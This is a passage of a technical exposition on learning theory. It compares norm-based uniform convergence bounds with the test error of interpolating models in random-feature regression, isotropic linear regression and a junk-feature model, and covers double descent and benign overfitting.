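The parameter count grows without limit down the table, while the norm halves. A bound of the form √(N/n) would therefore grow without limit, but both norm-based bounds fall. They correctly predict that test error falls with width, in a model with noisy labels and no explicit regularisation. Mei and Montanari proved that R falls strictly with width everywhere past the interpolation threshold. They also showed that R diverges at the threshold itself. T and U are never smaller than R, so they must diverge there too.

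For A and R the 1/ψ₁ rate needs no curve-fitting. Above the threshold, the formulas of Mei and Montanari simplify to

A = A∞ · ψ₁/(ψ₁ − ψ₂) and R = R∞ + K/(ψ₁ − ψ₂),

where A∞ and R∞ are the wide limits and K does not depend on width. At the settings above, R is about 0.287 + 0.615/(ψ₁ − 1.5).

The factor ψ₁/(ψ₁ − ψ₂), which equals N/(N − n), arises because the minimum-norm solution involves the inverse of an n × n matrix that sums the contributions of N random features. With few features this matrix fluctuates, and the average of its inverse is larger than the inverse of its average. For a sum of N independent Gaussian contributions, the ratio between the two is almost exactly N/(N − n). The squared norm is therefore twice its wide-limit value when there are twice as many features as examples, but only 11 per cent above it when there are ten times as many.

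The bounds' values are less encouraging than their direction. A model that always outputs zero has a test error of F₁² + τ² = 1.1. In the wide limit, U is 2.66, so the classical bound cannot certify that the interpolator beats this trivial model, although the interpolator's actual error is 0.29. T can certify it because its wide limit is just below 1.1, but at ten features per example T is still slightly above 1.1.

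U stays well above R even at α = 1, where the ball is just large enough to contain the minimum-norm interpolator and U has a wide limit of about 2.03. T is much more sensitive to α. Its wide limit drops from 1.01 at α = 1.5 to about 0.53 at α = 1.1, and at α = 1 T equals R because the ball contains no other interpolator. The gap between T and R therefore comes entirely from making the ball larger than necessary, whereas most of the gap between U and R comes from models that do not fit the training data.

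### How much the matching rate explains

Yang and colleagues conclude that both bounds "correctly predict" the fall in test error as the number of features grows. The bounds do match the test error in direction and rate, but the match in rate is less informative than it looks.

They found the exponents by evaluating the formulas numerically and fitting straight lines on logarithmic axes, not by deriving them algebraically. They consider the fits reliable because the curves contain no random error, and the algebra above confirms them for A and R. However, the definition of "same rate" is loose. Two quantities have the same power law if the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1, even if the constants in front differ.

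The exponent is also the default for anything that depends smoothly on 1/width. Here the width enters the equations for z₁ and z₂ only through terms in 1/ψ₁, and the squared radius αA is smooth in 1/ψ₁ as well. U and T were thus almost bound to approach their limits at this rate. The coefficients are more informative. For very wide models at the settings above,

- U ≈ 2.66 + 4.06/ψ₁
- T ≈ 1.01 + 1.29/ψ₁
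- R ≈ 0.29 + 0.61/ψ₁

All three coefficients are positive, which was not guaranteed. Extra width lowers U by over six times as much as it lowers the test error R, and T by about twice as much. The percentage changes are closer. Going from ten features per example to the wide limit lowers U by 10 per cent, T by 9 per cent and R by 14 per cent, so the percentage change in either bound gives a fair but somewhat low estimate of the benefit of width.

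Widening the model changes both the class of functions that the features can express and the radius of the ball. We can separate their effects by changing one while holding the other constant. Yang and colleagues do not report this split, but it follows from their equations.

The shrinking radius accounts for about two thirds of the 1/ψ₁ coefficient in U, and the change in the function class accounts for the rest. At the same radius, a narrow random-feature class gives a slightly larger U than a wide one, probably because chance makes some combinations of a few random features unusually large. At moderate widths, the split depends on which radius is held constant. U falls by 2.71 in total as the model widens from two features per example to the wide limit. It falls by only 0.41 if the squared radius stays at 5.48, its value in the wide limit, and by 1.00 if the squared radius stays at 10.96,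 its value at two features per example.

The class has the opposite effect on T, which rises from 1.83 to 2.42 over the same range of widths when the squared radius is held at 10.96. A wider model can interpolate with a smaller norm, so a ball of fixed size has more room for interpolators other than the best one, and some of them are worse. A ball with squared radius 5.48 contains no interpolator at two features per example, where the smallest squared norm of an interpolator is 7.30. The fall in T therefore comes entirely from the shrinking radius.

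With the radius held constant, T still approaches its wide limit as 1/ψ₁, but the coefficient is about −1.08 instead of 1.29. T therefore rises as the model gets wider, while the test error falls.

The explanation of why width helps thus depends largely on A, which uniform convergence takes as an input. In this model a formula gives A, but in most others someone has to train the model at each new width and measure the norm before applying the bound. A bound can legitimately use the norm, because measuring it requires no test data, but the bound then depends on the outcome of training and can't be used to predict it. Calculating U or T also requires knowing the test error of every model in the ball, and hence the data distribution. U and T show how good a norm-based guarantee could be at best, and a bound computed from training data alone would generally be looser.

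### The same bounds as the sample grows

The results change considerably when the model is already very wide and the number of examples grows. Yang and colleagues fitted the following exponents in the wide limit, again holding α constant. With label noise, they subtracted the unavoidable error τ² from U, T and R.

| Quantity | With label noise | Without label noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | grows as ψ₂ | constant |
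| U (excess over τ²) | grows as ψ₂^(1/2) | falls as ψ₂^(−1/2) |
| T (excess over τ²) | constant | falls as ψ₂^(−1) |
| R (excess over τ²) | falls as ψ₂^(−1) | falls as ψ₂^(−2) |

With noisy labels, ten times as much data cuts the interpolator's excess error to a tenth, leaves the excess of T roughly unchanged, and roughly triples U. So for the same model and the same kind of norm ball, the classical bound changes in the right direction as width grows but in the wrong direction as sample size grows. With clean labels, ten times as much data lowers U by a factor of about 3, T by 10 and R by 100. A bound can therefore converge to zero and still greatly understate how fast the model learns.

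The norm explains most of this contrast. In the wide limit the features enter only through an n × n kernel matrix, which is approximately

μ₁² · (inner products of the inputs)/d + μ⋆² · (identity matrix).

The first part lets the model learn a linear function that applies to all inputs. The second gives each training example its own component, which the model can use to fit that example's noise. Fitting the linear signal adds at most F₁²/μ₁² to the squared norm, however many examples there are. Fitting the noise adds about τ²/μ⋆² per unit of ψ₂, because each new example brings new noise to fit. For the shifted ReLU, μ₁² is 0.25 and μ⋆² is about 0.091. With F₁² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, the signal contributes at most 4, and the noise contributes about 1.1 per unit of ψ₂. At a hundred examples per input dimension, nearly all of the squared norm comes from fitting noise.

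The norm falls with ψ₁ because more features provide lower-norm ways to fit the same noisy labels, and it rises with ψ₂ because more examples add noisy labels to fit.

The step from A to U is heuristic. Yang and colleagues propose that U scales as the squared radius divided by √ψ₂. To check this, they made the squared radius grow as ψ₂ᵖ for five values of p between 0 and 1, and found that U scaled as ψ₂^(p − 1/2) each time. Standard Rademacher complexity arguments give the same B²/√n dependence for squared loss, so the standard upper bounds are already of the right order for a norm ball in this model. With noisy labels, B² grows in proportion to n, so B²/√n grows as √n.

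The norm can grow much faster in other settings. For noisy classification with kernel methods in a fixed number of dimensions d, Belkin, Ma and Mandal showed in 2018 that the norm of an interpolator grows at least exponentially in n^(1/d). The linear growth here is slower, but it still makes U useless for large samples.

Yet the interpolator's own error keeps falling. Mei and Montanari attribute this to self-induced regularisation, in which the μ⋆² term on the diagonal of the kernel matrix acts like a ridge penalty on the linear part of the model. The example-specific components fit the noise at the training points and have little effect on predictions elsewhere. But they contribute fully to the norm, and the worst model in the ball can have the same norm and a higher test error.

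### Whether T really fails

The constant excess of T is a weaker objection than the growth of U, because it depends on α. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) say they would expect the worst interpolator in a ball of α times the smallest norm to have a loss of α² times the noise variance, however large the sample. A constant α above 1 would then rule out convergence to the lowest possible error. They note that Yang and colleagues examined only such constant values and compared complicated expressions numerically. They leave open whether the gap would vanish as α approaches 1.

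The formulas support the objection. Yang and colleagues multiply the squared norm by α, so the predicted loss is ατ². As ψ₂ grows in the wide-limit equations, T approaches exactly this value, leaving an excess of (α − 1)τ². With τ² = 0.1, the excess settles at 0.05 for α = 1.5 and would settle at 0.01 for α = 1.1. The factor α also explains the noiseless rate. Without noise, the leading term of T is proportional to (α − 1)/ψ₂, which exceeds R for large samples because R falls as 1/ψ₂².

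The limiting excess therefore vanishes as α approaches 1. At α = 1, however, T covers only a single model rather than a class, and one has to calculate that model's error anyway. A practical training method may stop at an interpolator whose norm is a few per cent above the minimum, and a bound that covers this model needs some slack. For small samples, the slack raises the bound sharply. At ψ₂ = 1.5, ten per cent of extra squared norm allows a wide interpolator with an error of 0.53, nearly twice that of the minimum-norm one. For large samples with noisy labels, the increase becomes proportional to the slack, and T is then a good bound.

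U has no comparable defence. Its growth with ψ₂ remains at α = 1, because it comes from the size of A itself.

### Assumptions and later work

The theorem for U and T depends on two technical assumptions about random matrices that Yang and colleagues did not prove:

- For suitable λ, the penalised problem curves downwards by a fixed margin in every relevant direction, with high probability. For T, the feature matrix must also stay safely away from losing rank.
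- In the log-determinant calculation, one may exchange the order of two limits and take derivatives before or after them.

They believe that both assumptions hold under more natural conditions, but proving this would take substantial work. Heuristic calculations of this kind often use such assumptions without stating them, so there is no particular reason to doubt the formulas, but the result for U and T remains conditional on them. The formula for R has a smaller gap. Mei and Montanari proved it for ridge regression with a positive penalty, taking d to infinity and then the penalty to zero. They conjecture that the exact minimum-norm interpolator, for which the penalty goes to zero first, has the same limit.

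The theorem also requires an activation with two continuous derivatives, so it does not strictly cover the published curves, which use a shifted ReLU with a kink at zero. The plotted formulas are still well defined for this activation because they depend on it only through μ₁ and μ⋆. Mei and Montanari assume only a weaker form of differentiability, which ReLU satisfies, so the kink is unlikely to change the result.

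The linear target is a more serious restriction. When N and n are both proportional to d, a random-feature model can learn only the linear part of a target function. Mei and Montanari showed that, for a broad class of random nonlinear targets, the nonlinear part behaves like extra label noise. Yang and colleagues expect it to affect U and T in the same way. The noiseless rates would then apply only to exactly linear targets. For any other target, the norm, and therefore U, should grow with the sample size even if every label is correct.

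Extra features in this setting lower both the error and the norm by reducing random variation in the kernel, much as in lazy networks. They do not let the model represent more complicated patterns in the data. Because the first layer is fixed, the width result does not cover networks that learn their features.

Yang and colleagues expect similar calculations for other models to give different exponents but the same qualitative behaviour. Koehler and colleagues later proved a bound on T for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and say that extending such results to deep networks remains a challenge. *Near-Interpolators* (2024) uses random matrix theory to study models that nearly fit their training data, and leaves open whether uniform convergence could give non-vacuous bounds in that setting. *The φ Curve* (2025) derives exact relations between the random-feature model's test error and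 the norm of its weights, so test error can be plotted against the norm instead of width.

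## Test error plotted against weight norm instead of width

In random-feature regression, norm-based bounds fall with width largely because the norm of the fitted weights falls. Beyond the interpolation threshold, test error in this model is a linear function of the squared norm. In other models, such bounds can move in the right direction only if the norm and test error also fall together. But in linear regression with independent, equally strong features, the norm can fall while test error rises.

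### A straight line beyond the interpolation threshold

*Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *The φ Curve*, derives formulas for both the norm and the test error. It uses deterministic equivalents, which are non-random formulas that closely approximate a random quantity when there are many examples and features.

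The main example has n = 100 training examples and label noise of variance 0.01. The kernel of the infinitely wide model splits any function into a series of patterns. The eigenvalue of the k-th pattern, ξₖ = k^(−1.5), measures how strongly the kernel expresses it, so the model expresses the first few patterns strongly and the rest more and more weakly. The k-th pattern's coefficient in the target function is k^(−1.1).

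Let A be the squared norm of the output weights when every random feature is divided by √N, and let R be the test error. For the minimum-norm interpolator with N > n, the formulas reduce to

A = A∞ · N/(N − n) and R = R∞ + c(A − A∞),

where A∞ and R∞ are the wide limits. The slope c is the solution of

Σ ξₖ/(ξₖ + c) = n.

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, call each term of this sum the learnability of a pattern. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and the terms add up to n because n examples can determine only n quantities. Learnability is close to 1 for a pattern whose eigenvalue is well above c and close to 0 for one whose eigenvalue is well below it. The slope depends on the kernel and n but not on width, so widening the model moves it along a fixed line towards lower norm and lower error.

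The formulas give an exactly straight line when there is no penalty on the weights, and Wang and colleagues find that the line is nearly straight when the penalty is small. Mei and Montanari's formulas imply a similar line. At the settings Yang and colleagues used, test error rises by about 0.11 for each unit by which the squared norm exceeds its value in the wide limit.

Simon and colleagues approximate the slope c without test data as 1/trace(K⁻¹), where K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs. Multiplying this by the difference in squared norm between two widths gives an estimate of the difference in test error. In this model, the norm can therefore predict the direction, rate and size of the improvement from extra width. It does not give the test error itself, because R∞ also depends on the unknown target. The line is also not a uniform convergence bound, since it describes one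 particular interpolator rather than the worst model in a class.

The simulated points lie close to the curves for both error and norm, but the proof covers less. For large finite models, Wang and colleagues prove an error bound for the part of the norm that comes from fitting noise, but for the part that comes from the signal they prove only the limiting formula. Both results assume that certain quadratic functions of the features stay close to their averages.

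### Two models with the same norm

Evaluating the formulas for the main example gives the following values. The excess error leaves out the unavoidable noise of 0.01.

| Features N | Squared norm A | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4 | 0.138 |
| 64 | 21.7 | 0.154 |
| 200 | 21.6 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 0.022 |
| Wide limit | 10.8 | 0.017 |

The models with 64 and 200 features have almost the same norm, but the larger one has just over a third of the excess error. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for power-law features near the threshold, where underparameterised and overparameterised models follow parallel lines and the overparameterised line is lower. Even at a fixed sample size, test error therefore depends on which side of the threshold the model lies, as well as on its norm.

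Below the threshold, the error falls and then rises as the norm grows. In the example, its minimum is about 0.137, with nearly 50 features. Above the threshold, any model with more than about 135 features has an error below this minimum.

The double descent peak remains when test error is plotted against weight norm, although Wang and colleagues conclude that double descent does not exist when the norm measures a model's capacity. Norm and error both diverge at N = n, so the peak moves to the far right of the plot, and the curve returns along a lower branch as the model widens further. The change of axis is useful because the second descent becomes an ordinary fall in error as capacity falls. The second branch causes no ambiguity in comparisons between overparameterised models.

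Wang and colleagues also tried measuring capacity by degrees of freedom, which count how many patterns a model can effectively fit. The double descent peak remained in linear regression with a fixed number of features and a varying number of examples. Unlike the norm of the fitted weights, degrees of freedom depend on the inputs but not on the labels, so they miss errors that come from the target function.

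### The line moves as the sample grows

The line is different for each sample size. For the power-law features above, c shrinks as n^(−1.5), so a unit of norm matters much less in a large sample. In the wide limit, going from 100 to 10,000 examples raises the squared norm from about 11 to about 2,700, while the excess error falls from 0.017 to about 0.005. The quantity √(A/n), which sets the size of the norm-based complexity bound, rises from 0.33 to 0.52. The bound therefore moves in the same direction as the error when width increases but in the opposite direction when sample size increases, as it did in the calculation by Yang and colleagues.

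Wang and colleagues summarise such changes in a scaling law of the form

excess error ∝ n^a · A^b.

They let the number of features grow as n^q and vary the penalty as a power of n too. The exponents a and b depend on both choices. For the power laws in the example, with a sufficiently small penalty, there are three cases:

- If N grows more slowly than about n^0.45, the model is too small for the target and b is −4. Extra features raise the norm and lower the error.
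- If N grows faster than that but more slowly than n, fitted noise dominates and b is 0.4. Extra features raise both norm and error.
- If N grows faster than n, b is 1 and a is −1.5. The norm and the error then grow or shrink with n at rates that do not depend on q.

The last case is the overparameterised one, and its exponents describe the effect of more data, not more width. A scaling law keeps only the leading power of n, so it omits the width correction n/(N − n). The straight line at fixed n is more informative about width.

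### Norms of trained networks

Wang and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, with 20 per cent of the labels wrong. They varied the width, trained each network for 2,000 passes through the data, and repeated every run ten times. Test loss showed double descent. They then plotted it against four measures of the size of the weights, with mixed results:

- The sum of squared weights rose with width throughout, though more slowly past the threshold.
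- Spectral complexity, which combines the largest stretching factor of each layer with other norms of its weights, also rose throughout.
- Squared distance from initialisation rose up to the threshold, fell gently beyond it and eventually rose again.
- The path norm rose up to the threshold and fell beyond it. Past the threshold, test loss rose almost linearly with it, as in the random-feature model.

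To compute this path norm, one squares every weight, feeds in an input of all ones and adds up the outputs. The result is the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the product of the squared weights along each path. The pattern was similar when 10 or 30 per cent of the labels were wrong.

Three of the four measures therefore fail to follow the test loss at large widths. The path norm does follow it, but some of its fall with width would occur without any learning. These networks started from Xavier initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the total number of units in the two layers it connects. With 784 inputs and ten outputs, an untrained network then has a path norm of about 32 at 100 hidden units and about 17 at 1,000. Initialisation cannot explain the peak at the threshold, because the initial path norm has no peak there.

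Wang and colleagues do not claim any of these norms is the best measure of capacity. Their experiment also shows only a correlation on one small dataset, which is weaker evidence than a bound that holds for the trained network.

### When the norm falls and the error rises

The simplest counterexample is linear regression with isotropic features, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose there are p independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and the label is ⟨β, x⟩ plus noise of variance s². Let r² be the squared length of β, which stays fixed as p grows, and let g = p/n be greater than 1. We can then derive averages over the data in four steps.

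1. Let X be the table of features, with one row per example, and ε the list of noise values. The minimum-norm solution is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(Xβ + ε). It is the projection of β onto the space spanned by the n training inputs, plus a term that fits the noise.
2. The n inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space. On average, the projection keeps a fraction n/p = 1/g of the squared length of β. The fitted signal therefore has squared norm r²/g, and the part of β that the model misses has squared length r²(1 − 1/g).
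3. The fitted noise has expected squared norm s² · trace((XXᵀ)⁻¹). For Gaussian features this averages s²n/(p − n − 1), which tends to s²/(g − 1) for large n and p.
4. Because the features are isotropic, the excess error is the squared distance between w and β. The missed signal is perpendicular to everything in the fit, so its squared length simply adds to that of the fitted noise.

The results are

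squared norm = r²/g + s²/(g − 1),

excess error = r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1).

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) expresses the excess error as the squared norm plus r², minus twice the inner product of w and β. Fitting noise raises the squared norm and the error by the same amount, while fitting signal raises the norm but lowers the error.

With r² = 1 and s² = 0.1, the two quantities at first fall together and then separate:

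| Features per example g | Squared norm | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| 1.5 | 0.867 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.825 |
| Wide limit | 0 | 1 |

From g = 1.5 to g = 5, the noise term falls by 0.175 in both columns. But the fitted signal also shrinks, from 0.667 to 0.2, because the same n examples cover a fifth of the feature space instead of two thirds. Each added feature spreads the signal more thinly, so in the wide limit the model outputs zero for a new input and its excess error equals the full signal strength.

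Setting the derivative of the excess error to zero gives a minimum at g = r/(r − s), which is about 1.46 here. Beyond that point, a smaller norm always comes with a larger error. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal, there is no such minimum, and norm and error fall together at every width past the threshold. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that in this case the error falls only towards that of a model that always outputs zero.

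Accounting for the length of the inputs does not solve the problem. The inputs here have length X ≈ √p, which grows with width, so the relevant quantity is BX/√n rather than the radius B alone. With B equal to the norm of the fit, BX/√n falls from about 1.14 at g = 1.5 to 1.06 at g = 5. It falls much less than the norm does, but this is still the wrong direction.

Eliminating g from the two formulas gives a hyperbola, which Wang and colleagues also derive. At equal norm, overparameterised models lose their advantage and have higher error than underparameterised ones. At a squared norm of 1.1, an underparameterised model with half as many features as examples has an excess error of 0.1, while the overparameterised model has 0.56.

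Tuning the penalty on the weights does not restore the link between a smaller norm and lower test error. Wang and colleagues show that, at the best penalty for isotropic features, the excess error equals r² minus the squared norm, so a smaller norm means that the model has recovered less of the signal and has a higher error.

### Conditions for norm and error to fall together

Isotropic data alone do not cause the failure. Suppose the inputs have 5n independent components and the target stays fixed, but the model sees N random linear combinations of the components instead of the components themselves. With the same signal and noise as before, the formulas of Wang and colleagues give

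excess error = 0.825 + 4(A − 0.225).

As N grows from 2n to 10n, the squared norm falls from 0.45 to 0.25 and the excess error falls from 1.725 to 0.925. Both are falling towards exactly the values that the ordinary linear model has at g = 5, although that model's error was rising as it reached them.

In the first case, each new feature is a new independent input, so the space in which the model searches for the signal keeps growing. In the second, each new feature is another random combination of the same 5n inputs, which brings the model closer to a fixed infinite-width limit.

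The counterexample also does not require a changing target. The isotropic formulas depend on β only through its length, so they still apply when the labels depend only on features the narrower model already has and every added feature is irrelevant. The norm still falls, because every fit available to the narrower model is also available to the wider one, so a falling norm is not evidence that the new features are useful.

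Random nonlinear features alone do not ensure that test error falls with width. Hastie and colleagues analysed a model whose features come from a random network layer with a purely nonlinear activation. The labels are a linear function of those same features, so widening the model also changes the target. The test error has the same limit as in linear regression with isotropic features, so it can rise with width in the same way.

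Extra inputs do help in two other cases they studied. If the model lacks some of the inputs that determine the labels, the missing inputs act like additional noise, and adding them reduces that noise. With a strong signal and enough missing information, the lowest error can occur beyond the interpolation threshold, although the error eventually rises again with isotropic features. In their latent-space model, each feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, which also determine the target, so adding features averages out the measurement noise. For natural choices of the parameters, the error falls throughout the overparameterised range.

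*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* showed that, for isotropic inputs, extra random features never raise the test error of ridge regression with the best penalty at each width. Simon and colleagues extend this result to any target and any kernel eigenvalues, which gives broader support to the idea of a fixed limit. Their explanation is that a wider model better approximates the infinite-width one. Their proof starts from a formula for test error that they derived non-rigorously, by treating the features as Gaussian. The formula closely matched experiments with random ReLU features on 256 CIFAR-10 images.

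Their theorem concerns error, not norm, and it assumes a tuned penalty, whereas the straight line holds for the minimum-norm interpolator. The two settings coincide if the best penalty is zero. Simon and colleagues find that this happens for power-law features in the wide limit when the noise is small enough relative to the error the model would make without noise. In the main example of Wang and colleagues, the ratio of noise to that error is about 0.82, below the threshold of about 0.93, so interpolation should be close to the best choice there. With more training examples and the same noise, the ratio would exceed the threshold.

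In these models, test error reliably falls as the weight norm falls when the data and target stay fixed and the new features are random samples from the same distribution, scaled so that the kernel converges. The target need not be specially aligned with the kernel. If each new feature adds an independent direction of equal variance, the norm tracks the error only while the change comes mainly from fitted noise rather than lost signal. Wide lazy networks are close to the first case, but networks that learn their features may not be.

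## Proofs in linear regression with many irrelevant features

In linear regression with isotropic features, every added feature has as much variance as the existing ones, and test error can rise with width while the norm of the weights falls. The outcome is different if the features become weaker as their number grows. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) analyses a model of this kind that is simple enough for exact proofs. As the training set grows, the two-sided gap over a norm ball diverges, but the largest test error among interpolators of nearly minimal norm approaches the correct value.

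### Irrelevant features as a ridge penalty

Each input has d_S signal features and d_J irrelevant ones, which Zhou and colleagues call junk features. All are independent Gaussians with mean zero. Each signal feature has variance 1, and each junk feature has variance λ/d_J. The label is a fixed linear function of the signal features plus noise of variance s². The width is p = d_S + d_J. Only d_J increases as the model widens, and the total variance of the junk features stays at λ.

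As d_J grows with n held fixed, the minimum-norm interpolator turns into ridge regression on the signal features alone:

1. Split the table of features X into a signal part S and a junk part J. The minimum-norm formula contains the inverse of XXᵀ, which equals SSᵀ + JJᵀ.
2. Each diagonal entry of JJᵀ is a sum of d_J squares with mean λ/d_J, so it tends to λ. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of d_J products with mean zero, and it tends to zero. JJᵀ therefore tends to λ times the identity matrix.
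3. The weights on the signal features tend to Sᵀ(SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, which is the ridge regression solution with penalty λ.
4. The weights on the junk features fit whatever the ridge solution leaves over at the training points. The junk features of a new input are almost perpendicular to those of every training input, so these weights barely affect its prediction.

The model therefore fits every noisy label and still predicts like a regularised one, much as the random-feature model does in its wide limit. This depends on keeping the total junk variance fixed. If that variance grew with d_J, the penalty would grow too, and the model would eventually predict zero for every new input, as it does with isotropic features. If the variance shrank to zero, the norm of the weights would diverge.

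Let r² be the squared length of the true weights. For large n, the excess error of the ridge solution is roughly r²(λ/(n + λ))² + s²d_S/n. The first term comes from shrinking the signal and the second from the noise. Both vanish as n grows, if λ grows more slowly than n. With n = 10,000, λ = 100, ten signal features and r² = s² = 1, the excess is about 0.001. The model interpolates noisy labels, yet its test error approaches the lowest possible value, which theorists call benign overfitting. A method is consistent if its test error approaches that value.

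### The least that an interpolator must pay

At finite width, fitting the noise has a cost. Zhou and colleagues calculated its minimum from the interpolator with the lowest test error, which only someone who knew the true weights and the covariance of the inputs could find. Any interpolator differs from the true weights by a vector v that fits the noise exactly, and its excess error is the variance of ⟨v, x⟩. Rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1 turns this variance into the squared length of v. The best choice of v is then the minimum-norm fit to pure noise, which has an expected squared length of

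s² · n/(p − 1 − n).

For n = 100 and s² = 1, the lowest expected excess error any interpolator can have is 1 at p = 201, 0.1 at p = 1,101 and 0.01 at p = 10,101. The formula for this minimum holds for Gaussian inputs with any covariance. The minimum shrinks as 1/p for large p. If p grows only in proportion to n, the minimum stays above zero, so no interpolator is consistent. This limit does not apply to methods that leave some training error. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, can be consistent with p proportional to n if only a few features matter.

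### Two-sided bounds as the sample grows

The proofs about uniform convergence in this model first let the width go to infinity for each fixed number of training examples n, then let n go to infinity. They therefore describe how bounds for an infinitely wide model change with more data, but do not test how the bounds change with width.

To fit the noise, the interpolator needs a squared norm of about s²n/λ, plus a term that stays bounded. With n = 10,000, λ = 100 and s² = 1, this is about 100. A ball of that size also contains models whose training error is lowered by chance correlations. Each signal feature is independent of all the junk features, but some combination of the junk features, with a weight vector of length 1, has a sample covariance with it of about √(λ/n) = 0.1. If the true weights are close to zero, a model with a squared weight of 50 on the signal feature and another 50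 on this combination, with the opposite sign, has a test error of about 51 and a training error about 10 lower.

Zhou and colleagues proved that the largest two-sided gap over the ball grows at least in proportion to s²√(n/λ), so it has no limit. They expect the one-sided gap to diverge too. The example supports this, because its test error is larger than its training error. Centring the ball on the true weights does not help.

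A norm ball also contains many models that the training method would never produce. Following a construction by Nagarajan and Kolter, Zhou and colleagues therefore considered the smallest class that a bound could use. They set aside a small share of unusual training sets and collected only the models that the algorithm produces from the rest. Even this class has a two-sided gap of at least 3s² in the limit:

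1. Take a typical training set and reverse the sign of every junk feature. The reversed set is just as likely as the original, so the typical sets must include some such pair.
2. Training on the reversed set gives the same signal weights as before but makes the junk weights fit the noise with the opposite sign.
3. On the original training set, the new model therefore subtracts the noise where it should add it. Its errors there are about twice the noise, so its training error on that set is about 4s².
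4. Its test error still tends to s², which leaves a gap of 3s².

An interpolator has zero training error, so its gap equals its test error, and a bound that proves consistency must tend to s². The argument covers many interpolators besides the minimum-norm one, including the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. However, the model in step 3 does better on new data than on the original training set, so it does not rule out a guarantee about test error. For one-sided bounds, a suitable class exists whenever the algorithm is consistent, but finding it may require proving consistency first.

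### The case for restricting the class to interpolators

The troublesome models in these arguments all have large errors on the training set, so a model trained to zero training error cannot be one of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed using T, the largest test error among the interpolators in the norm ball.

One objection is that this class depends on the training data, so the bound is weaker than uniform convergence over a fixed class. Zhou and colleagues reply that learning theory has long used this form for problems without noise. Leslie Valiant's founding paper of 1984 relied on it, and standard textbooks begin with it. It was less clear whether such a bound could be tight enough when the labels are noisy. Zhou and colleagues quote Mikhail Belkin, who said in a 2019 talk that no uniform bounds had tight enough constants to explain interpolation, and that there was "no reason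 they should exist".

In the junk-feature model, such a bound does exist. Let A be the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator and R its test error. For a ball of radius B that contains it,

T = R + κ(B² − A) + remainder.

Here κ is the largest variance of ⟨u, x⟩ over all unit vectors u with Xu = 0. Adding such a vector to the weights does not change any training prediction, so κ measures variance that is absent from the training data. The remainder is at most 2√((R − s²)κ(B² − A)), and it vanishes in the limit because the minimum-norm interpolator is consistent. The proof uses the same duality theorem for a single quadratic constraint as the random-feature calculation.

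The unseen variance is small because a change in the signal weights changes the training predictions unless the junk weights cancel it. Cancelling a signal change of squared length a² on all n examples requires junk weights of squared length a²n/λ. In a vector of length 1 that leaves the training predictions unchanged, the signal part therefore has squared length at most about λ/(n + λ).

With n = 10,000, λ = 100 and s² = 1, the squared norm is about 100 and the unseen variance about 0.01, so their product is about 1, the noise variance. As n grows, the norm diverges and κ shrinks, but the product stays at s². If the radius of the ball is α times the smallest possible norm, the extra term κ(B² − A) tends to (α² − 1)s², so T tends to α²s². An interpolator whose norm is 10 per cent above the minimum therefore has a test error of at most 1.21s² in the limit. If the norm exceeds the minimum by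 a fixed amount, the test error still tends to s², because the minimum grows and so α tends to 1.

Low norm alone does not guarantee a small test error, and neither does interpolation alone, but the combination does.

### Gaussian width and benign overfitting

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a simpler bound holds for many other distributions:

T ≤ B² · E‖x‖²/n + a vanishing term,

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input. In the junk-feature model, B² is about s²n/λ and E‖x‖² is close to λ when λ is large, so the bound gives s². The constant in front has to be exactly 1, since with a factor of 2 the bound would tend to 2s² and could not prove consistency. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari had proved a similar bound in 2010, but with a factor of 200,000 log³ n.

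Koehler and colleagues proved the conjecture for Gaussian inputs with any covariance, and for classes of other shapes. They measured the size of a class by its Gaussian width, which is the average, over random inputs x, of the largest |⟨w, x⟩| that any w in the class attains. For a norm ball this is B times the average length of an input. The main term of their bound is the squared Gaussian width divided by n. Their proof has four main steps:

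1. Rescale the inputs so that their covariance is the identity. An interpolator then differs from the true weights by a vector v that satisfies Zv = ε, where Z is a table of independent standard Gaussian numbers and ε is the noise.
2. Apply Gordon's theorem on Gaussian processes, which allows them to replace the whole table Z by two random vectors, G with n entries and H with p entries. The condition on v becomes ‖G‖v‖ − ε‖ ≤ ⟨H, v⟩.
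3. G and ε are nearly perpendicular, so the square of the left side is close to n(‖v‖² + s²), which is n times the test error. Hence the test error is at most about ⟨H, v⟩²/n.
4. The largest value of ⟨H, v⟩ over the class is close to its Gaussian width.

For linear functions of Gaussian inputs, the Rademacher complexity equals the Gaussian width divided by √n. The bound for interpolators is therefore the square of this complexity. For inputs of fixed size, the bound is of order B²/n instead of B²/√n. It stays constant when noise makes B² grow in proportion to n, as T does in random-feature regression.

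To show benign overfitting, Koehler and colleagues also needed a limit on the norm. They divided the directions of the input space into a few strong ones and many weak ones. Let k be the number of strong directions, V the total variance of the weak ones, and D their effective number, defined as V² divided by the sum of the squared variances. An interpolator can fit the noise through the weak directions, so the smallest norm is at most about r + s√(n/V). Together with the bound on T, this limits the test error to about

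(s + r√(V/n))².

The minimum-norm interpolator is therefore consistent if k/n, r²V/n and n/D all tend to zero. In the junk-feature model, k is d_S, V is λ and D is d_J. The width can now grow along with n, as long as it grows faster, instead of going to infinity first. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler had found nearly the same conditions in 2020 by analysing the interpolator itself, and Negrea and colleagues recovered them by applying uniform convergence to a surrogate model. The approach through T also covers other low-norm interpolators.

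### The interpolator bound at finite width

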